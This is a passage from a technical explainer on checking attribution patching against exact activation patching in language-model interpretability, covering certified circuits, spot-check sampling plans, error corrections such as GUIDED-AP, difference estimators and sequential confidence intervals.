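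### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* offers a formal guarantee against changes in the dataset. The procedure deletes each prompt with probability $p$, searches for a circuit on the prompts that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the search includes it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and certified as outside if the search excludes it with a probability above $\tau$. The method makes no decision about the rest. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same after any

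$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts.

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the paper's default for image models, the guarantee covers only one edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 edits. But with 500 prompt pairs, each search would then use only about five, so only components that the search selects or rejects very consistently would be certified.

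The certificate doesn't show that attribution patching agrees with exact patching, because errors that recur across prompts can make a wrong result more stable. If a component's gradient is close to zero on every prompt, attribution patching will exclude it from nearly all 1,000 circuits. The method will then certify that the component is outside the circuit, even if its exact effect is the largest in the model.

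### Many components or many prompts

With a fixed number of runs, the analyst can test many components on a few prompts each or a few components on many prompts. The better choice depends on what they want to estimate.

Suppose they want the error rate, meaning how often an attribution score for one component on one prompt pair is off by more than a chosen tolerance. Some components have higher error rates than others. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between components, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between prompts for the same component. One component's average over $m$ random prompts then has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$. Averaging over $n$ random components, each with its own random prompts, divides this by $n$:

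$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm} = \frac{m\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{R},$$

where $R = nm$ is the total number of runs. For a given $R$, the variance is lowest when $m = 1$. A second prompt for the same component gives new information only about that component, while a new component gives information about both sources of variation.

Suppose the true error rate is 20%, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.12. With 10,000 runs, which take about eight minutes, the results would be:

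| Prompts per component | Components | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 | 500 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 500 | 20 | 4.5 percentage points |

This works only if the analyst draws separate prompts for each component. If all components share the same $m$ prompts, and some prompts cause more errors than others, the variance gains a term $\sigma_p^2/m$, where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance in average error rate between prompts. Testing more components doesn't reduce this term.

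One prompt per component can't show how many components are important, because importance depends on each component's average effect across prompts. Suppose a component's effect is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the threshold for importance is an average effect of 0.10 in absolute value, the component isn't important, but its effect on a single prompt would exceed the threshold 53% of the time.

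To recognise an important component with 95% probability when its average is a distance $d$ above the threshold, the analyst needs about

$$m = \left(\frac{1.645\,s_i}{d}\right)^2$$

prompts. With the same standard deviation, a component with an average effect of 0.15 needs about 25. A component with an average effect of 0.11 needs about 610, or 275 of the 500 pairs if the certificate covers only those. It is therefore sensible to use a few prompts for most components and many for those near the threshold.

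### Why noisy averages lower the correlation

Sampling noise also makes the two methods seem to agree less than they do. Let $\sigma_\mu^2$ be the variance between components in their true average effects, and suppose that the standard deviation across prompts, $s$, is the same for every component. The share of the variance in the measured averages that reflects real differences between components is

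$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + s^2/m}.$$

If the attribution scores have no sampling noise of their own, the measured Pearson correlation is the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of variance in the exact averages that is not noise. This effect is called attenuation. If half the variance is noise, a true correlation of 0.95 will be measured as 0.95 × √0.5, or about 0.67.

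Suppose this is the situation with 20 prompts from a wider population. Other sample sizes would give:

| Prompts per component | Share of variance that is real | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 83% | 0.87 |
| 500 | 96% | 0.93 |

The analyst can estimate $\lambda$ by splitting each component's prompts into two random halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across components. If this correlation is $r_h$, then $\lambda = 2r_h/(1+r_h)$ for the full set. In the example with 20 prompts, two halves of ten would have a correlation of about 0.33, which gives the correct $\lambda$ of 0.5. Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ corrects for the noise. With few components, the correction can be very imprecise and may produce a correlation above 1, so the analyst should also report the uncorrected figure.

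### The same prompts or different prompts

The correction for attenuation assumes that the noise in the exact averages is unrelated to the attribution scores. This is wrong if both methods use the same prompts. A prompt on which a component has an unusually large exact effect will often give it a large attribution score as well, so including that prompt tends to raise both averages.

Using the same prompts for both methods isolates the approximation error. If attribution patching were perfect, the correlation would then be 1 even with a single prompt, apart from rounding errors. A comparison on different prompts tests whether scores from one set predict exact effects on another. In the example where half the variance is noise, even perfect attribution patching would have a correlation of only 0.5 if each method used its own 20 prompts.

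Both comparisons are useful, and the running example allows both without extra runs because the analyst already has attribution scores for all 500 pairs. If they exactly patch a component on 20 of the pairs, they can compare the result with the average attribution score on those 20 and with the average on the other 480. If the result agrees well with the average on the same 20 pairs but poorly with the average on the other 480, the problem is too few prompts or too much variety among them, and a better gradient method won't fix it.

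### A cheaper set of spot-checks

Suppose the 500 pairs come from ten templates with 50 pairs each. The analyst could proceed as follows.

1. Write an eleventh template, generate 50 pairs from it and leave them out of the search.
2. Run a pilot. Patch 100 random components from the remainder on two pairs from each of the ten templates. This takes 2,000 runs, or under two minutes.
3. Estimate the standard deviation across prompts from the pilot and from the verified list, where exact effects on all 500 pairs are available.
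4. Choose $m$ and a follow-up level below the threshold for importance.
5. Draw a new random sample of components and patch each one on $m$ pairs. Spread the pairs evenly over the templates and draw them separately for each component.
6. Patch every component whose average reaches the follow-up level on all the remaining pairs, and classify it by its average over the full 500.

Spreading the pairs over the templates matters because pairs from one template tend to give similar effects. If effects from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, and the analyst draws $m$ pairs in total with $q$ from each template, the effective number of independent pairs is $m/(1 + 0.3(q-1))$. Twenty pairs from one template are equivalent to only about three independent pairs, while two from each of ten templates are equivalent to about 15. If the certificate covers only these ten templates, sampling evenly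 from them does better still, because differences between the templates no longer add to the standard error.

Suppose the threshold is 0.10, and the pilot suggests that important components have standard deviations of at most 0.15. With 20 pairs, the standard error is at most about 0.033. If the analyst follows up every component whose average is at least 0.04 in absolute value, an important component that is checked has at least a 96% chance of being recognised.

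Checking 3,000 components on 20 pairs takes 60,000 runs, or 50 minutes. If 60 of them (2%) reach the follow-up level, patching those on the other 480 pairs takes another 28,800 runs. The same follow-up rate gives the remaining rows of this table, where the limits assume that the checks find no missed components:

| Components checked | Pairs per component | Computing time | Missed components, at most |
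|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 | 21 hours | 38 |
| 3,000 | 20, then follow-up | 1.2 hours | 39 |
| 13,900 | 20, then follow-up | 5.7 hours | 7 |
| 39,800 | 20, then follow-up | 16 hours | 0 |

When 3,000 components are checked, using fewer pairs raises the limit on missed components only from 38 to 39, because each one's chance of being found falls only from 7.5% to 7.2%. With fewer pairs, the analyst could even check all the remaining components in less time than 3,000 took on all 500 pairs. Finding no missed components would then rule out even one at 95% confidence, since it would have at most a 4% chance of going undetected.

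These limits depend heavily on the 96% figure. Suppose a component responds to only one name, with an effect of 5 on ten of the 500 pairs and zero on the rest. Its average effect of 0.10 makes it important, but 20 random pairs have about a 67% chance of including none of those ten. The standard deviation of its effect is about 0.7, far above the assumed maximum. If all missed components were like this, a check of the whole remainder that found none would still allow for up to seven of them. The analyst can reduce this risk by spreading the pairs over names as well as templates, and by following up any component that has a large effect on even one pair.

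The eleventh template tests whether the results extend beyond the original ten. Patching the 60 important components on its 50 pairs takes 3,000 runs, or two and a half minutes, and shows how many remain important. The analyst can also run attribution patching on the new pairs and exactly patch any component that enters the top 200. A bad result would show that the certificate shouldn't extend to new templates, but a good result is weaker evidence, because if the model handled one in ten possible templates differently, a single new template would miss the difference 90% of the time.

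## Using the exact measurements to correct the cheap scores

Each exact patch shows the error of one attribution patching score. If other components have similar errors, the analyst can use that error to correct their unchecked scores. The corrected scores can be considerably more accurate on average if the patched components resemble the unpatched ones.

### One shift for all the unpatched components

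Zhang and colleagues noticed that errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases they examined in Gemma-2-9B, this was true for at least three quarters of a layer's neurons. Their method, GUIDED-AP, estimates the shared part of the error from a small sample of exact patches and adds it to the score of every neuron that wasn't patched. The steps below use 256 exact patches per layer.

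1. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group. These 64 are the pilot sample.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest scores outside the pilot.
5. Use the exact effect of every patched neuron, and add the median error to the scores of the rest.

Suppose a model has only five components, and the analyst can afford two exact patches:

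| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 1.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching score | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Error | −0.90 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

Patching the two components with the largest scores, A and B, leaves errors of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10 on C, D and E, for an average error of 0.058 over all five components. GUIDED-AP instead patches one component at random and then the remaining component with the largest score. If the random component is D, the analyst patches A next and adds 0.09 to the scores of B, C and E. Their errors shrink to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the average over all five falls to 0.008.

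A pilot that measures only one component is risky. If the randomly chosen component had been A, the analyst would have subtracted 0.90 from scores that were already about 0.10 too low. With 64 measurements, a few components like A hardly move the median, but they can still move the mean. On Gemma's name task, shifting by the median lowered the average error by 17%, compared with only 5% for the mean of the same 64 errors. Dividing the neurons into groups mattered much less, since a uniform random pilot did about as well on Gemma.

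Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with spending the same running time on exact patches of the largest scores alone. They tested neurons in three layers of each model, and GUIDED-AP reduced the average error on every task:

| Model | Names | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

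The result for Qwen3-32B on names comes from only ten prompts, while each Gemma result comes from 100.

The correction requires a pilot, which uses up patches that could have gone to neurons with large scores. On Gemma's factual task, the resulting loss was small. The best possible common shift would have removed about 27% of the error. Estimating the shift from 64 neurons lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, and patching fewer neurons with large scores lowered it by about a third of a point.

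These corrections improved scores that were already good. On 30 of the Gemma name prompts, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.47% of the total size of the exact effects. Verifying the largest scores reduced this to 1.29%, and GUIDED-AP reduced it to 0.95%. The Hessian-vector correction, applied to the 256 largest scores, reduced it to 1.32% and took about seven times as long as GUIDED-AP. On a new architecture with much larger errors, a common shift would help only if those errors also had a common part.

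The errors are small enough that the part they share could come from rounding. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same clean-run metric, so a rounding error in that metric would shift all the effects together. Zhang and colleagues checked this by recomputing the model's final step in 64-bit precision. With the original corrections, the improvement on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%. Refitting the corrections to the more precise measurements brought it back up to between 16% and 25%. Rounding in the final step therefore doesn't explain most of the gain.

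### Corrections learned from earlier prompts

A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so the analyst can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, patching the heads with the largest scores on each prompt. They averaged the errors of each head they had measured at least once. They then added this average to the head's mean attribution score on 100 new prompts, where they did no exact patching.

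On factual completion, the correction lowered the error in the heads' average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5. It changed the scores of only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, so most of the error must have come from a small group. Using the 1,600 exact effects without the attribution scores gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the correction, depending on the model and task. A few measurements per head can give a good estimate of the average error in its attribution score, even though they estimate its average effect poorly.

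Learning the corrections takes time that the analyst could use to run exact patches on the prompts under study. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it makes up for that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, verifying the largest scores was better than correcting them in every setting. The running example has 500 pairs, near the bottom of the projected range, so the correction might not be worthwhile there.

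### Two failures caused by unrepresentative samples

The errors found by patching the 256 largest scores are a poor substitute for a pilot. Zhang and colleagues shifted the unpatched scores by the median of these errors, which increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The average error almost doubled on the name task in Gemma and nearly quadrupled on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-32B.

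Among the five components, A and B have the largest scores, and the median of their errors is −0.395. Adding this median to the scores of C, D and E raises the average error from 0.058 to 0.295, because A's error is very different from theirs. Components with large scores often get large patches or sit on steep parts of a curve, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be typical.

On the name task in Qwen2.5, the corrections learned across prompts raised the error in average effects by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that selection is again the cause, this time the selection of prompts. They measured a head only on prompts where its score was among the largest, and its error on those prompts may differ from its error on others.

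Suppose a head has a large score on one prompt in five. The score's error is −0.50 on those prompts and +0.02 on the rest, so its average error is −0.084. An analyst who measures the head only when its score is large will conclude that the average error is −0.50. Correcting every score by that amount leaves an average error of 0.416, about five times as large as before. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large, and this one has the right sign but is about six times as large.

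In another experiment that fits this explanation, they estimated the corrections from random curvature probes, which cover every head on every calibration prompt. These corrections lowered the error on the same Qwen2.5 task by about 8%. On factual completion, though, they lowered it by 46%, which was less than the exact measurements did. The two methods differ in more than the choice of heads, so repeating the exact measurements on randomly chosen heads and prompts would be a better test of the explanation.

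### Lower average error and missed components

None of these corrections reliably improved top-ten recall, which was already nearly perfect for neurons on a single prompt. Neither the exact measurements nor the curvature probes clearly improved recall for average effects.

Zhang and colleagues also used the learned errors to choose which heads to verify, which sometimes reduced the average error but worsened top-ten recall. In one setting on Qwen3-8B's name task, choosing heads based on the curvature probes lowered the average error by 11%, but recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. In some settings with only 16 verifications per prompt, recall fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

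This is unsurprising, because a common shift corrects the error that most components share, while a missed component usually has an unusual error. The saturated component in the earlier sigmoid example had an exact effect of −2.63 and a score of −0.06. Shifting every score by 0.02 would improve thousands of ordinary scores but leave this component just as hard to find. An analyst who corrects the scores still needs spot-checks or group tests to bound the number or size of the missed components.

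### The difference estimator

Some quantities do come with a guarantee, however bad attribution patching is on the new model. The simplest is the average effect of $N$ components. If the analyst patches a random sample $s$ of $n$ components, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s}(\Delta_i - g_i).$$

The first term is the average attribution score of all the components, and the second is the average error in the sample. Averaged over all possible random samples, the second term equals the mean error over all components, which is the amount by which the first term is off. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the scores are random numbers.

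Survey statisticians have called this the difference estimator since the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to machine-learning predictions. In one example, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images when a computer's predictions for the other images were also used, and 449 when they weren't. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas for an average are identical, as *Prediction-Powered Inference* had briefly noted.

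In the five-component example, the average score is 0.67 and the average effect is 0.57. Patching one component chosen at random gives an estimate of −0.23, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 or 0.77. These estimates average exactly 0.57, but each is more than 0.18 away from it. An unbiased method can therefore still give an inaccurate estimate on a single draw, especially when a few components have very large errors.

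The guarantee also requires correcting by the mean error. GUIDED-AP's median shift of about +0.10 would improve four of the five scores but move their average from 0.67 to 0.77, further from the true average. The median is therefore more useful for estimating typical components than for estimating the average, which calls for the mean.

The standard error has the same formula as for a random sample of prompts, except that it uses the numbers of components and the standard deviation of their errors. In the running example, suppose the analyst wants the average size of an effect in the remainder of 39,800 components, so both methods use absolute values. The average score is 0.0040, and exact patching of 1,000 random components shows that the scores are too low by 0.0010 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.010, the corrected estimate is 0.0050, give or take 0.0006 at 95%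 confidence. If the exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.025, reaching the same precision without the scores would take about 5,500 exact patches.

Scores that correlate weakly with the effects can make the estimate less precise than using the exact measurements alone. If scores and effects are equally spread out, the scores help only when their Pearson correlation with the effects is above 0.5. The correlation for the robot-control model π0.5 was 0.089, so using the scores would increase the standard error by 35%.

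A tuned version multiplies the scores by a factor estimated from the sample, which shrinks towards zero when the scores are uninformative. With a large enough sample, it is never less precise than the exact sample alone. But *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimating the factor can reduce precision in small samples. For normally distributed data, tuning improves precision only if the correlation between the scores and the exact measurements exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of exact measurements. A correlation of 0.089 would require about 130 exact measurements before the scores helped.

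### Conditions for the guarantee

The scores must not depend on the sample used to correct them, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) points out. Plain attribution scores meet this condition because they come from gradients, without any exact patching. GUIDED-AP's corrected scores depend on the pilot, which determined the shift, so certifying them requires a fresh sample. Reusing the pilot can bias the estimate and make it look more precise than it is, according to *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026).

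Like the spot-checks, the difference estimator allows heavier sampling where errors are likelier. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, divide each measured error by its selection probability $\pi_i$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(\Delta_i - g_i)\right),$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the analyst patches component $i$ and 0 otherwise. This works only if every component has a known chance above zero, which rules out patching only the largest scores.

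A single correction for the whole model can also leave comparisons between its parts biased. Suppose the errors average +0.05 for attention heads and −0.01 for neurons. A single correction adds the same number to both averages, so the difference between them is still wrong by 0.06. Mozer shows that a larger sample doesn't reduce this kind of bias. Sampling heads and neurons separately and giving each group its own correction fixes this.

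### Which quantities it covers

Prediction-powered inference can estimate averages, quantiles such as the median, regression coefficients and, more generally, the solutions of convex optimisation problems. All of these depend on averages over the population, so we can correct them using an average error measured on a random sample.

The estimator also works for the number of important components, because that number is $N$ times the average of a variable that equals 1 for important components and 0 for the others. The scores contribute nothing to this estimate if they are all below the threshold in the remainder, because attribution patching then predicts a count of zero there and the estimator only scales up what the spot-checks found. If the spot-checks found nothing, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The exact hypergeometric limit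 is the right method in that case.

This correction can't produce a reliable full ranking, because that requires information about each component separately. The average error shows how far off the scores are as a group, but not which components have the large errors, and adding the same number to every signed score leaves their order unchanged. The analyst can estimate the rank of a component they have already patched by estimating how many others have larger effects. They can't do this for an unpatched component, because they don't know its effect.

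*Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* (Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard, 2025) presents a method for this harder problem, including the case where a ranking method that needs little compute stands in for one that needs much more. The method gives each item an interval that contains its true rank with a chosen probability. In a test on ranking food images, with 2,000 items of known relative order and 8,000 new ones, the 90% intervals covered 31% to 41% of the whole list on average. Intervals that wide would span more than 12,000 places among 40,000 components. At the 90% level, about one interval in ten can be wrong, and the intervals for a few dozen missed components could easily be among those.

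Ranking is more practical when every item has some exact data of its own. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by combining human votes with an AI judge's predictions. The method corrects the judge's predictions separately for each pair of models and uses the known probability of choosing each pair for a vote.

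An analyst could also apply the difference estimator across prompts to each component on the verified list. They would patch the component on 20 random pairs, average its errors, and add the result to its mean attribution score on all 500. Suppose the component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs, but its error has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The standard error is then 0.011, compared with 0.033 from averaging the 20 exact effects alone. Reaching 0.011 with exact effects alone would take about 136 pairs. If the component's gradient is near zero on every pair, its attribution scores are near zero too, and the estimate is about as precise as the average of the 20 exact effects.

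## Deciding whether the agreement is good enough

A search found no published level of agreement above which attribution patching counts as reliable on a new model. Wulff and Cangelosi found very different correlations in their two robot-control models and warned against assuming that reliability carries over between architectures, but they didn't say what correlation would be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues compared methods by the error that remains after equal computing time, which ranks the methods but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

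The closest thing to a pass mark is the reliability-score threshold of 0.3 in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. It applies to individual components, and analysts use it to decide which scores to correct. Zhang and Wang recommend anything from 0.1 to 0.3 when compute is limited, so 0.3 isn't a firm cutoff. At 0.3, the test flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and they don't suggest that any of these shares should rule out attribution patching on that model.

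The analyst has to set the standard for agreement based on how they plan to use the scores. A universal pass mark probably wouldn't help much, because an error that is harmless for one purpose can make the scores unusable for another.

### Which check decides for each use

| Use of the scores | Check that decides | What the analyst can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting components for exact patching | Missed components in the remainder | False positives, wrong sizes, overall correlation |
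| Reporting a ranking | Top-k recall | Errors that scale every score equally |
| Reporting effect sizes | Error on the reported components | Rank correlation |
| Claiming that no other component matters | Spot-checks, group tests and a search for backups | Good agreement on the verified list |

For shortlisting, the sizes of the scores don't matter, because exact patching will replace them. False positives cost only computing time.

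A ranking needs more than a good overall correlation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives both Kendall's coefficient and the share of the true top five attention heads that attribution patching found, for seven combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Kendall's coefficient | Top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 0.35 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.57 | 88% |
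| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.58 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.65 | 87% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 0.69 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 47% |

The ranking with the highest correlation had the worst top-five recall. With a pass mark of 0.6 for Kendall's coefficient, an analyst would have accepted the ranking that missed more than half of the top five and rejected the one that found 88%. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the coefficients use scores averaged over prompts and the recall figures appear to be averages of single-prompt results. Even so, an analyst who wants to publish a top five should measure top-five recall.

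If the goal is to estimate effect sizes, whether the agreement is good enough depends on how large the errors are, not on whether the components are ranked correctly. A learned correction can reduce these errors, even if it doesn't help find components that attribution patching missed.

The claim that no other component matters is the hardest to support. Exact patching of single components can't fully establish it, because two components that back each other up may each have zero effect when patched alone. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate individual effects don't imply that a set of components will reproduce the behaviour when patched together. Checking only single components therefore supports only the claim that no other component has a large effect on its own.

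### The risk of accepting a bad method and of rejecting a good one

Factories make a similar decision when they accept or reject a large batch after testing a few items from it. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on quality control, a plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, the largest number of defective items the sample may contain for the batch to pass. In the running example, the batch is the remainder of 39,800 components, a defective item is a missed component, and the plan is 3,000 spot-checks with an acceptance number of zero.

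A sampling plan risks passing a bad batch, which quality engineers call the consumer's risk, and failing a good one, which they call the producer's risk. The operating characteristic curve shows both by plotting the chance of passing against the true share of defective items. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user chooses a defect level that should usually pass, one that should usually fail, and the acceptable risk of error at each.

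If attribution patching missed $m$ components, each has about a 7.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them and the method passes is about $(1 - 0.075)^m$. The second plan in this table allows one missed component in the sample, but it checks about 4,620 components to keep the risk of passing a method that misses 39 at the same 5%.

| Components missed | Chance of passing: 3,000 checks, none allowed | Chance of passing: 4,620 checks, one allowed |
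|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 68% | 89% |
| 10 | 46% | 67% |
| 20 | 21% | 31% |
| 39 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

The original plan is good at rejecting very bad methods. A method that missed 100 components would pass less than 0.1% of the time. But one that missed 10 would pass about 46% of the time, so the plan can't reliably reject a method like that.

Whether that is a problem depends on the use. With 60 important components on the verified list, missing 10 means a recall of 86%, which may be fine for a first look at a mechanism. This plan rejects a method with that recall more than half the time, which is too often for an analyst who would be happy with 86%, but it still accepts the method too often for one who needs 95%. Changing the acceptance number alone would not fix this for either analyst. If the plan allowed one hit in the same 3,000 checks,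 a method that missed 39 components would pass about 20% of the time, so a fairer plan needs more checks.

Plans that allow no hits are popular because they need the smallest sample, but a smaller sample can mean more work overall. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, simulated legal document reviews that stopped once the software had found enough of a random sample of relevant documents. The software had to find every document in the smallest valid sample, which had 14, but could miss two in a sample of 30. In one of nine document categories, the most expensive of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with the smaller sample as with the larger one, because the review had to continue until the software found the last few documents. They also point out that a single labelling mistake has serious consequences when a perfect result is required.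 Similarly, one misclassified spot-check would make a good method fail under the zero-hit plan.

### Stopping when the results look good

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the analyst chose the number of measurements in advance. Suppose the analyst instead computes an interval after every 500 measurements and stops as soon as one supports the method. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, but with ten equally spaced looks at an average, the chance that at least one misses is about 19%.

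Lewis and colleagues show the bias in a simple case where every document in a large collection is relevant and the reviewers want to find half of them. The reviewers draw ten documents at random beforehand and stop when they have come across five of the ten. The estimated recall is then 50%, but the true recall averages about 45%, because the reviewers always stop just as the estimate reaches its target. Lewis and colleagues correct for this by requiring the reviewers to find more of the sample before stopping. To claim 80% recall with 95% confidence from a sample of 30 documents, the reviewers must find 28 of them, instead of the 24 that the naive rule requires.

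An analyst could use the same rule to decide how far down the ranking to verify. They would patch random components until they had found 30 important ones, then verify components in rank order until they had reached 28 of those 30. If about 100 of the 40,000 components were important, finding the first 30 would take about 12,000 exact patches, so the rule is more practical when important components are more common.

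Spot-checks also become unreliable if they are repeated until one passes. Lawyers sometimes do this with elusion tests, reviewing more documents after each failure until a sample is clean. The overall process is then invalid, even though each test may be valid by itself. If an analyst kept tweaking attribution patching without improving it, a method that missed 39 components would pass each new round of spot-checks about 5% of the time, and at least one of five rounds about 21% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by limiting the number of rounds in advance and dividing the 5% chance of a false pass among them. With five rounds at 99% confidence each, 3,000 clean checks in a round would show that at most 58 components were missed, instead of 38.

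Under the zero-hit plan, it is always safe to stop and reject a method at the first hit, because the remaining checks can't change the result. If a method missed 100 components, the first hit would come after about 394 checks on average. Rejecting a bad method therefore takes much less time than accepting a good one.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity provides intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. The quantity to certify, $\theta$, is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over the stated distribution of prompts and interventions.

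If the analyst fixes the number of runs $n$ beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval that extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed average. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points. The interval after run $n$ gets a share of $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which is 3.0% for the first run, 0.76% for the second, and so on. These shares add up to 5%, so with 95% confidence every interval in the series contains $\theta$ at once. Such a series is called a confidence sequence.

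These intervals are wide because they ignore how much the scores vary. A second construction imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a candidate value $c$ for the average. After $n$ runs with scores $Y_t$, the capital is

$$K_n(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - c)\bigr),$$

where the gambler chooses each bet $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If $c$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore rule out any candidate against which the gambler has reached 20.

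Suppose every score is 1 and the candidate is 0.90. Asiaee limits each bet to one half, so the capital grows by at most 5% per run and needs at least 62 runs to pass 20. In a test that compared a network with an exact copy of itself, the method took 64 runs to certify agreement of at least 90%, slightly more than the minimum because the bets start at zero and take a few runs to grow. The Hoeffding sequence took 889 runs.

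Asiaee applied both methods to a circuit of 13 attention heads for name completion in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the clean activations of all 13 heads, and measured what fraction of the lost logit difference came back. This fraction, clipped to the range 0 to 1, averaged 0.972. Certifying that the mean was at least 0.90 took 102 samples with betting and 1,875 with the Hoeffding sequence. A Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed in advance would have needed about 356. Betting needed far fewer samples here because the scores varied little from prompt to prompt.

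In another experiment, Asiaee checked the results after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

The analyst can also direct more tests at suspected failures by drawing each test from the stated distribution with probability $1 - \alpha$ and from one that favours likely failures with probability $\alpha$. The analyst then multiplies each test's score by a weight, which is the test's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. If the stated distribution is uniform and the analyst aims 30% of the tests at the 40% of components with high reliability scores, the weight is about 0.69 for those components and 1.43 for the others.

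This reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased but usually slows certification. In one of Asiaee's tests, it raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131. In a harder case, the median was 1,217 with plain random sampling, 1,708 with a fixed preference for likely failures and 3,800 with a preference that adapted to earlier results. Plain random sampling is therefore the sensible default for a certificate. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures, but the evidence for that is thin. Adaptive sampling needed a median of 118 samples to show that a poor method was poor, while plain random sampling needed 88, and each figure comes from only five repetitions.

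### Applying it to attribution patching

The GPT-2 result certifies circuit recovery, because restoring 13 heads together brings back most of the behaviour. It doesn't show whether attribution patching scored each head accurately. Using the method to test attribution patching is a simple extension of Asiaee's work.

For component $i$ and prompt pair $p$, let the score be

$$Y_{ip} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\Delta_{ip} - g_{ip}| \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

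The average of this score is the rate at which attribution patching agrees with exact patching to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The analyst draws a component and a prompt pair at random, runs one exact patch, records 1 if the two methods agree and 0 if they don't, and updates the interval for the agreement rate. They can stop and accept attribution patching when the lower limit passes, for example, 95%, or stop and reject it when the upper limit falls below that threshold.

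Asiaee's digit-recognition tests also used scores of 0 and 1, so they suggest how many runs certification would take here. With a true agreement rate of about 99%, certifying a rate of at least 95% took 252 runs, compared with 6,888 using the Hoeffding sequence. In the running example, 252 runs take 13 seconds of computing.

The choice of components matters far more than the choice of interval. If only 1% of the effects in the remainder are larger than the tolerance, a useless method that gives every component a score of 0 would have an agreement rate of 99%. The analyst should test only components whose unverified scores they intend to report, such as those ranked 201st to 2,000th, and compare the agreement rate with the rate that all-zero scores would get on the same components.

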